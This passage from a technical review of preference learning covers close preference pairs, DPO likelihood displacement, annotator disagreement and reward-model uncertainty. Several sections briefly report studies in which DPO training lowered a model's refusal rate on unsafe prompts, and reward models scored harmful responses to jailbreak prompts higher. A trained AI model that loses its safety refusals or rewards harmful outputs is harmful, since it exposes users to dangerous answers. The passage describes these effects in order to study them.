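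The formula also omits labels that favour the worse response. With those included, the average squared gap on a pair is u²p(1 − p), which equals the information about overall scale from the previous section. The labels that are noisiest by this measure are therefore also the most informative about the scale.

In their experiment on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the Llama-2-7B policy's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 80% of the time when the reward model had trained on all the pairs, and 90% of the time when it had trained on only the 60% of pairs with the largest differences. The filtered reward models ranked test pairs about as accurately as the others but with more confidence, which is what parameter inflation would produce.

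### Large gradients on wrong labels

The case against uncertain pairs in DPO also rests on the gradient weight σ(−m), where m is the implicit margin. The full gradient for one pair is

−β σ(−m) [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

The weight keeps growing towards 1 as the margin becomes more negative, so it has no peak. Qi and colleagues state that it is largest at zero, although they also give its limit at minus infinity as 1. The first statement holds only because they set negative margins aside as inverted preferences.

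However, their selection rule puts those pairs first. If the selecting model disagrees with a tenth of the labels, the lowest tenth of the ranking contains only those disagreements, so it excludes pairs where the model narrowly agrees with the label.

The gradient argument has two further gaps. The weight depends on the margin under the model being trained, but Qi and colleagues usually select pairs with a different model. The size of the gradient also depends on the bracketed term. In a linear reward model, the corresponding term is the difference between the two responses' features, which is so small for the boiling-point pair that it produces almost no gradient even with a weight of 0.5.

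A large gradient fixes a serious mistake if the label is correct, but an incorrect label with a large gradient can cancel the effect of many correct ones. The weight is 0.98 at a margin of −4 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. If the brackets are equally large, the gradient from a label that contradicts the model this strongly is therefore about 55 times as large as the gradient from one that agrees with it equally strongly.

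*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) warns that DPO can amplify noise in this way and proposes a weight that falls again when the margin is very negative. With α = 6 in its formula, for example, the weight peaks at a margin of about −0.3, then drops to half its peak as the margin becomes more negative. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also recommends damping updates on pairs known to be weak or wrong.

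Damping has a cost, because it also weakens correct labels on pairs that the model has badly wrong, and a single label seldom settles which is which. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how well anyone could do. Suppose we know the true reward difference d, and a label is as likely to be reversed as not. The best possible guess about whether it was reversed is still wrong with probability

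1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

That is 50% at a tie, 38% at a difference of 0.5 and 5% at a difference of 3. So we can often detect reversed labels on clear pairs, but do little better than chance on the closest ones.

This argument is stronger against difficult pairs than against close ones. If a model has correctly learned that two responses are nearly equal, the weight is about 0.5 whichever response is labeled as preferred.

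### When both responses become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-probability ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the chosen response less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

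The simplest explanation comes from Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After one small training step, approximately,

change in log π(y⁺) = C (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

change in log π(y⁻) = C (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

where C is positive. Raising the chosen response's probability also raises the rejected one's if the two gradients overlap, and lowering the rejected response's probability pulls the chosen one down. Suppose ‖g⁺‖² is 4 and ‖g⁻‖² is 9. If the inner product g⁺·g⁻ is 2, the chosen response gains 2C and the rejected one loses 7C. If it is 5, the chosen response loses C and the rejected one loses 4C. The margin grows in both cases.

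In simplified settings, Yuan and colleagues prove that the inner product of two responses' gradients grows as the responses share more tokens. Even then, the chosen response can lose probability only if the rejected response's gradient is the larger of the two, which they often observed in practice. If the two responses were identical, their gradients would be too, and training on the pair would not change their probability.

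The lost probability moves to other responses. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point in training, averaged over ten runs.

We can see why with made-up numbers. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of the token's vector with a hidden state. Let the vectors be (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents negation. If the token vectors stay fixed, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, (−1, 1). A step of that size changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", but "Yes" rises relative to both. This happens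 because subtracting two similar vectors removes most of the meaning they share, and the remainder can point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the model's hidden states over each response, giving H⁺ and H⁻, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

This has the same form as the condition for the chosen response to lose probability in Yuan and colleagues' formula. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores, and sets with higher scores consistently produced larger falls in the chosen response's probability. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the falls.

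The CHES score and the reward difference measure different things. The score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because hidden states for different responses usually have positive inner products. The Moon pair would therefore probably score high if the short answer won the vote and low if the long one did, although its reward difference is zero either way. Razin and colleagues correct for length when they filter data by the score.

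In their most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts and used DPO to teach models to prefer refusing. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented this drop. Adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen response's probability also prevented it, though it improved refusal rates less than filtering did. They suggest that displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction-following, where the probability may go to other good answers.

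Later work has confirmed displacement but weakened it as a reason to drop close pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that the probability of many chosen responses fell severely after one pass through a summarisation dataset, and that a modified loss limited the fall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding a term for the chosen response largely suppresses the fall. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep the pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods but take them out of the DPO loss. Instead, they make small random changes to the model, check which changes raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's, and combine the results into an update.

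Clear pairs can also cause trouble. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which training against a response that is already very unlikely moves probability towards whatever the model favours most. The effect is weaker when the model might plausibly have written the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates easily from the chosen ones. Removing close pairs would leave all of these easy negatives in the dataset.

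### Why random labels need not bias the fit

The Bradley-Terry model already predicts random labels on close pairs, so finding them there is no evidence against it. Suppose response A beats response B with probability p, and let m be the model's reward for A minus its reward for B. Averaged over labels, the gradient of the loss with respect to m is

σ(m) − p

which is zero when the model predicts the true probability. At a tie, labels for A and labels for B pull equally hard in opposite directions once m reaches zero. More generally, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, show that a loss of this kind equals the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, plus a constant that the model's preference predictions do not affect. The randomness of the labels goes into the constant.

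When 38% of labels favour the worse response, the model learns from those labels that the difference is 0.5 and not 3. If the model is correctly specified, dropping these pairs loses data without removing any bias.

Dropping pairs can even introduce bias if the decision depends on the label. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the formula. If training multiplies the loss by g⁺ when the label favours A and by g⁻ when it favours B, the fitted reward difference becomes

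log(p / (1 − p)) + log(g⁺ / g⁻)

A filter on the absolute margin is equally likely to keep a comparison whichever response won, so the second term is zero. But suppose a judge prefers A and a filter drops half the labels that disagree with it. The second term is then log 2, and a true preference of 75% for A becomes a fitted preference of 86%. Filters based on validation loss or signed margins can cause this kind of shift because both measures depend on which response won.

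Careless labelling distorts close pairs less than clear ones. Liang and colleagues prove that flipping a fixed share η of labels at random moves a fitted probability of p by 2η|p − ½|. If a tenth of labels are flipped, a 95% preference becomes 86%, a 60% preference becomes 58%, and an even split stays even.

### When random labels do harm

The reply relies on averaging over labels, but most datasets hold only one label per pair. The loss on a single label, −log σ(m), keeps falling as m rises. Even if annotators would split evenly on a pair, the best fit to one label is therefore complete certainty in whichever response was chosen. Buying enough labels to fix this for each pair is expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that it takes 97 annotations to estimate an even split to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

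Noise in individual labels tends to average out when many pairs depend on the same few weights, but a large language model has enough parameters to memorise each label separately, including the noise. Memorising a random label on a close pair can also require a more extreme change than memorising one on a clear pair. For example, if two responses differ by 0.1 in a single feature, a linear reward model needs a weight of 30 on that feature to reach a margin of 3, and the same weight gives a margin of 60 on a pair that differs by 2. Early stopping limits this damage. Recording how divided the annotators were also helps, though the effect depends on how the loss uses that record. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) shrinks the gradient as the recorded preference approaches an even split, which prevents overreaction but also keeps the model from learning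 that the split was even.

Displacement can occur even when the preference model is correct. The Bradley-Terry model constrains only the difference between two responses' rewards, and that difference can be exactly right while both responses lose probability to a third.

Unlike random errors, systematic errors don't average out with more labels. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the reward of the longer response in every pair. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, this raises the log-odds of choosing the longer response by 0.5 in clear and close pairs alike, so dropping the close pairs doesn't remove the bias.

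The case for filtering is much stronger if the judge always picks the response with the higher score, as the reward model that labelled some versions of UltraFeedback did. The bonus then changes the winner only when the shorter response is better by less than 0.5. Dropping every pair with a real difference below 0.5 would remove all the wrong labels, but we would need a second judge without the same bias to find those pairs. Filtering on the biased judge's own margins with the same threshold would also remove all the wrong labels, but it would keep pairs in which the longer response is better by 0.1 and drop pairs in which the shorter one is better by 0.9. The remaining data could therefore still teach the model to prefer long responses.

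## Human labelling: why people disagree on close pairs

To find out how often real annotators disagree, and why, researchers can have several people label the same pair or ask one person twice.

### How often annotators agree

Zhang and colleagues counted diverging preferences in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, and four annotators per pair said which response was better and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators per pair scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between these scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

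Agreement between annotators was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa is 0 if annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Indifference explains only part of the disagreement, because on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

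People are also inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called that response "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for that 15-point gap runs from about −7 to 37 points. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a change, so 59% is further above chance than it would be if participants had only two options.

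The researchers decided that slight preferences were too inconsistent and trained their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, which left 291 of 673 strict preferences. The information formula suggests that this discarded a lot of useful information. If someone picks response A with probability p each time, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the disagreement rate estimates the label variance, p(1 − p). The estimated variance is 0.21 for slight preferences and 0.13 for strong ones. With equal feature contrast, a label on a "slightly better" pair would then carry about 1.6 times as much information as a label on a "much better" pair. But this holds only if the variance comes from nearly equal rewards and not from inattention.

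Agreement also depends on the task. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs using a fixed protocol with four labels, two of which were kinds of tie. All three gave the same label to 70 pairs, and all three differed on only 5. Fleiss' kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.71. So people can agree that two things are equal when they have a label for it.

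Strict rules can also lead annotators to agree on the wrong answer. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get their annotators to agree, but ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights.

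### Three reasons for a split vote

Kraus and Kroll divide disagreement into noise and signal. Noise comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, and it hides a true label. Signal appears when people have to use their own beliefs and experience, so no single label is correct. The boiling-point pair fits neither description, since its annotators can be attentive, share the same tastes and still split evenly. A split vote can therefore come from noise in the ordinary sense (carelessness or error), from equally good responses, or from stable differences between people.

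Asking the same people again separates some of these. Let pᵢ be the probability that annotator i picks response A, and let p be the average over annotators. Then

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is the label variance when each label comes from a randomly chosen annotator. The first term on the right is how much each person's label varies from one occasion to the next, and the second is how much people differ from each other. In the boiling-point pair, every pᵢ is 0.5, so all of the variance (0.25) is within people. In the Moon pair, five annotators have a pᵢ of 1 and five have a pᵢ of 0, so all of the variance is between people. If everyone votes a second time, the Moon votes stay the same and about half of the boiling-point votes change.

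Asking a person to judge the same pair again can't distinguish carelessness from equally good responses, because both make the person inconsistent. To tell the two apart, researchers need pairs with a known answer, which careless annotators also get wrong. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or abnormal behaviour. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, classifies sources of disagreement as systematic or random because a model can learn only the systematic ones.

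There is some direct evidence that annotators differ in stable ways. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reversed order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but two different annotators rating the overall similarity of the same pair were within one point of each other only 78% of the time. However, these were similarity judgements, and people may be less consistent about which response they prefer.

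Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to build a list of causes of disagreement. Three of them then classified another 50 from each, sometimes assigning several causes to one pair. The table gives the most common causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
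| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. The table supports this, but not conclusively. An annotator who chose the longer answer may have wanted the detail, or may have skimmed both and picked the one that looked more thorough. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. Repeated votes from the same annotators would be a better test, because choices based on taste should persist across votes, unlike those that come from skimming.

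On MultiPref, a language model acting as a judge named a winner for 73% of the pairs on which people agreed and 74% of the pairs on which they diverged, but for only 43% of the pairs that most people called a tie. A developer who discards the judge's ties would therefore remove many of the pairs that most people called a tie and keep most of the pairs on which people diverged.

### How one reward function combines different people

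If people want different things, a reward model has to combine their preferences somehow. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they had. The paper proves that if every pair of responses is compared equally often and data are unlimited, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others.

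The gradient from the previous section explains why. It vanishes for response a when

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a preferred to b)

so each response's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. The left side rises with r(a), which means that the response with the most wins gets the highest reward.

Suppose five annotators compare responses A, B and C. Three of them rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but all five annotators prefer B to C. B's win rates add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and A's add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the reward model ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known defect of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head vote.

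The choice of pairs can therefore determine which option the model ranks first. A model fitted only to the two close pairs, A against B and A against C, ranks A first. If a filter keeps only the unanimous pair, B against C, the data contain no information about A. A's three supporters could also put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

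Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. For illustration, suppose that 80% of users are from richer families and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 units, but users vote against it four to one, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out.

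The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Ordinary lapses of judgement might meet that condition, but the grant example doesn't. For the general case, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also tested a real case of hidden context. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion was used. They had reward models score pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness pairs scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness pairs and 25% for one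 trained on both. A filter for split votes couldn't have found this conflict, because each pair has only one label and the disagreement is between different pairs.

### Minority opinions under DPO

DPO can make a model almost always express an opinion that only a modest majority of people prefer. Suppose 80% of people prefer an answer expressing one opinion to an answer expressing another. The Bradley-Terry model fits a reward difference of log 4. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the majority opinion by exp(log 4 / β), which is 4¹⁰, or about a million, when β is 0.1. A model that started out giving both opinions equally often would almost never give the minority one. Even with a 55% majority, it would give the majority opinion 88% of the time. Training usually stops before the model reaches this optimum, but it pushes the model in this direction.

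Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *No Preference Left Behind*, using survey questions on global issues and the distribution of answers in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 wrote responses expressing each opinion, and the researchers built preference pairs in which the chosen opinions followed each country's distribution. They then trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, which are small and now old models. Under DPO, the implicit margins grew for majority preferences but stayed negative and kept falling for minority preferences.

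A negative margin is not a fault in itself. If two people label the same pair in opposite ways, their labels have equal and opposite margins, so a model that correctly learns an 80% majority must have a negative margin on the other 20% of labels. The better evidence is how far each model's distribution of opinions was from the survey's. Yao and colleagues measured this with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The results for Pythia-2.8B were:

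| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Applying DPO to the fine-tuned model moved it much further from the survey distribution. GPT-2 Large showed the same pattern, and its distance for the United States rose from 0.261 after fine-tuning to 0.385 after DPO.

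The researchers propose an alternative called Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO). The model first states an opinion, such as "somewhat good job", and then writes a response that expresses it. One part of the loss trains the model to state each opinion about as often as it appears in the survey. The other part is an ordinary DPO loss, except that both responses' probabilities are conditional on the opinion behind the chosen response. Labels from two people with opposite views then no longer contradict each other, because each label applies to a different stated opinion. Training with the DPO part alone did little to match the survey, so the improvement came mainly from the first part.

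GDPO requires data on the opinion behind each preference, which most preference datasets don't record. Yao and colleagues also trained a separate model for each country. GDPO suits only some disagreements. A chatbot could reasonably vary its opinion of a trade policy to reflect a population, but few users would want it to give the wrong orbital period for the Moon 10% of the time because 10% of annotators missed the error.

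### What Meta did with close pairs

Meta described its use of graded preferences in two papers. For *Llama 2* (2023), annotators chose between two responses and said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or that they were unsure). Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Their accuracy on held-out pairs fell steadily with the grade:

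| Stated preference | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The developers also say that annotators agreed more often on the more distinct pairs, but they give no figure. An accuracy of 55% on the closest pairs doesn't show that the reward model failed to learn from them, because if people choose between two responses almost at random, even a model that knows their preferences perfectly can't predict their choices much better than chance.

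Close pairs were also common. The safety model's overall accuracy of 64.5% implies that at most 44% of its test pairs were in the top two grades. The share of close pairs grew as the chat model improved, because annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses. A rule that drops close pairs therefore discards more of the pairs annotators were paid to label as models get better.

Meta kept the close pairs in training and used the grades to set a margin in the loss:

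loss = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − margin)

The larger of two versions set the margin at 3 for pairs graded "significantly better" and at 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker grades, so the model had to put a wider gap between the two scores in clear pairs. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% overall, but fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on the closest pairs. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, which the developers thought could cause problems in reinforcement learning.

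Meta dropped the margin in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) because it helped less as the data grew. It still collected four grades of preference, but used only pairs with the top two grades for reward model training and DPO, and discarded the rest as too similar. Annotators could also improve the chosen response by editing it, and the edited version then ranked above the chosen response, which ranked above the rejected one. Editing can produce two nearly identical texts, one of which is clearly better. For example, if someone corrected the orbital period in the long Moon answer, hardly anyone would prefer the uncorrected version.

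These papers describe Meta's choice to discard close pairs but don't show whether it helped. Meta also changed much else between the two models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't compare training with and without the discarded pairs. It does report that a strict quality filter on coding examples for supervised fine-tuning lowered benchmark scores at first, mainly because the filter removed too many of the hardest prompts.

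The public version of HelpSteer2 also omits pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to put them back for their study. According to Lambert, developers most commonly reduce graded labels to "chosen" and "rejected", and using preference strength in training has not become standard.

### Response time as extra information

Asking for a grade takes the annotator some extra effort, but the labelling software can record response times with almost none. Psychologists have long found that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that adding response times has already made learning more data-efficient in simpler problems with linear rewards.

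The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a running total of evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average drift v equal to the difference in utility between the two options. The person chooses the first option if the total reaches b before −b, and the second otherwise. The probability of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), so if response times are ignored, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The average response time is b·tanh(bv)/v, or b² when v is zero.

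Response times can separate the two example pairs without asking anyone twice. With b = 1, every annotator has v = 0 in the boiling-point pair, so the votes split evenly and take 1 unit of time on average. In the Moon pair, suppose that half the annotators have v = 3 and half have v = −3. The votes still split evenly, but they take only about 0.33 units on average. When votes are split, slow responses suggest that the two answers are equally good, while fast responses suggest that people want different things.

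Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the same idea to estimate a population's average utility, which can't be estimated from choices alone. They count each vote as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that is larger for faster votes, and take the average. They prove that this estimate is correct in expectation for any mix of preferences, even if each anonymous person votes only once. In the Pell Grant example, the few students who badly need the information would answer quickly, so their votes would count for more. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically that a model given only a new person's choices can't always adapt to their preferences, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

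The estimate relies on everyone having the same threshold b. If thresholds varied, a cautious person with strong preferences would look like a hasty person with weak ones. Careless annotators who click at random without reading are also very fast. Their votes would cancel out on average, but the large weights on fast votes would make the estimate much noisier. Long answers also take longer to judge, however strongly someone feels about them. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for varying thresholds and for time spent taking in the options. Their real-world test used choices between rewards received at different times, not language model responses, and they note that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

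*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's labels, and uses only the order of the times. If someone decided one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, training pushes the reward difference to be larger for the first. In simulations, the method matched standard Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. The language-model experiments used annotator agreement instead of response time as the sign of a strong preference.

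## Can reward models tell ignorance from ambiguity?

The arguments for and against uncertain pairs could each be right about different pairs. If so, a developer would buy labels for pairs where the reward model lacks relevant training data and skip pairs on which people would split anyway. For example, the developer would pay for votes on the Moon pair early in training but never on the boiling-point pair. This requires the reward model to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty before anyone labels the pair. Several kinds of reward model are supposed to do this, but most tests of them show only that a score rises when predictions are uncertain, not which kind of uncertainty raised it.

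### Why one label per pair is not enough

With one label per pair, a reward model can't distinguish true ties from clear preferences that follow a pattern it hasn't learned. Suppose every pair in one dataset is a true tie, while in another, response A wins 95% of the time on half the pairs and 5% of the time on the other half. In both datasets, about half the labels favour A, and nothing the model has learned predicts which ones.

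A second vote from a different annotator would help distinguish ties from a hidden pattern. Two votes on the same pair agree 50% of the time if every pair is a tie, and 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) if there is a hidden pattern that each vote follows 95% of the time. Second votes on 100 pairs would be enough, since about 50 would agree in the first case and 90 in the second. The agreement rate would show how much of the apparent noise is real, but not which of the pairs without a second vote it comes from.

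*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses this direct approach for reinforcement-learning agents. It measures epistemic uncertainty by how much several networks disagree, and aleatoric uncertainty by how much repeated annotations of the same item vary.

Without repeated labels, a model has to treat similar pairs as repeats. Single votes on many pairs like the Moon pair can then reveal the even split, but this depends on which pairs the model treats as similar. The votes might also look evenly split because the model ignores something that would help predict them, such as how hurried the prompt sounds.

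Reducing several votes to a majority label makes the problem worse. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, point out that fitting more models to such labels doesn't recover the disagreement that the majority label removed. Majority labels also vary less than individual votes. If 80% of annotators prefer A, the majority of five annotators favours A 94% of the time, so a model that fits these labels perfectly will underestimate the ambiguity.

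Labels from a language model can lose the same information. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note that preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same hard label. They suggest asking the judge for a probability and training with a loss such as the Brier score, the squared difference between predicted and actual values. Using probabilities as labels likely matters more than the choice of loss, since the usual log loss is also lowest at the true probability.

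### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

An ensemble is a set of reward models that fit the same data but may differ elsewhere. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built theirs in four steps:

1. Copy a pretrained language model several times.
2. Replace each copy's final layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a reward.
3. Give each copy its own version of the dataset, in which every comparison has a weight of either 0 or 2, chosen at random.
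4. Train all the layers of each copy, then measure how much the copies' preference probabilities vary on a new pair.

The variance across the models' predictions is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, because it should shrink as more data makes the models disagree less. The average prediction gives the aleatoric part.

Training many full models takes a lot of compute, so later researchers often have the models share most of their network. In one design, a frozen language model turns each response into an embedding (a list of numbers), and many small networks, called heads, each turn that embedding into a reward. An epistemic neural network replaces the heads with a single network that takes an extra random input, called the epistemic index. Each value of the index gives a different reward model. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) put such a network on top of the last-layer embedding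 of Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and left the language model unchanged. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the same kind of network to choose preference pairs. To measure uncertainty about a pair, one should score both responses with the same index, then repeat with other indices and see how much the reward difference changes.

The spread of reward models' scores for a single response can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models shared a base model and training data, but the variance of their scores for the same accepted response ranged from 3 to 14. Some of that variance may be meaningless, because only the difference between two responses' scores affects the predicted preference. For this reason, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty on (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))² when training ensembles, to keep the two scores centred on zero.

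Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the variance among K models has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for five models and 32% for twenty. If one pair has twice the true variance of another, five models will rank the two in the wrong order 26% of the time, assuming that their predictions are independent and normally distributed.

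Reward models with the same pretraining do not make independent predictions. Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too alike because all of them started from one language model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) later reported that even reward models built on different base models have limited diversity if those base models share their pretraining data. If every model in an ensemble has the same blind spot, they all agree and the ensemble detects no epistemic uncertainty.

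Researchers also differ on what disagreement measures. *UBP2* (2026), a method for robot control and similar tasks, treats disagreement among its dynamics and value models as a mixture of both kinds of uncertainty. For its reward models, it instead uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which, like BALD, removes noise that the individual models have learned to predict. However, the divergence can't identify noise that the labels never revealed.

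### A Bayesian last layer

Another approach keeps one reward model and calculates how uncertain its final weights are. The embedding serves as the feature list φ(y), and the reward is w·φ(y). Before training, the weights have a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ. Training finds the most probable weights, and a Laplace approximation then fits a Gaussian around them, with the inverse of this matrix as its covariance:

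H = λI + sum over labelled pairs of p(1 − p) x xᵀ

The matrix H is the Fisher information from the theory of close comparisons, plus a term for the prior. For a new pair with feature contrast x, the standard deviation of the reward difference is √(xᵀH⁻¹x). This standard deviation estimates epistemic uncertainty and is large when earlier pairs covered the direction of x poorly.

The Bayesian method in *RewardUQ* leaves out the weights p(1 − p), because they change whenever the model's estimates change and recomputing the whole sum is slow. Without them, the covariance depends only on which pairs have labels, not on which response won. Evenly split votes therefore reduce the uncertainty as much as unanimous ones, so with this estimate, disagreement among labelers can't make a pair look like it needs more labels.

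But the shortcut makes the standard deviations less accurate. Suppose the model has seen 100 labels on pairs that differ by 1 in a single feature. Ignoring the prior, the unweighted formula gives a standard deviation of 0.1 for the reward difference. The weighted formula gives 0.2 if the pairs are ties and about 1 if the better response wins 99% of the time. The unweighted result is too small by a factor of 2 in the first case and about 10 in the second, so multiplying every standard deviation by the same constant can't correct both.

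*RewardUQ* also applies the formula to single responses instead of contrasts. A feature that both responses to a prompt always share, such as the topic, cancels from every contrast, so no label can reduce the uncertainty about its weight. With λ = 0.01, a shared feature with a value of 1 adds 100 to the variance of both scores, even if the variance of their difference is small.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) aims to capture both ambiguity in people's preferences and the model's ignorance. It represents ambiguity by making each response's features random, and ignorance by making the final weights random. The whole dataset shares the same weights, so many labels can narrow them down, but each response's features stay random. Any single label reflects both kinds of uncertainty, so separating them depends on an assumption about how the noise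 is structured.

### Models that output a distribution of rewards

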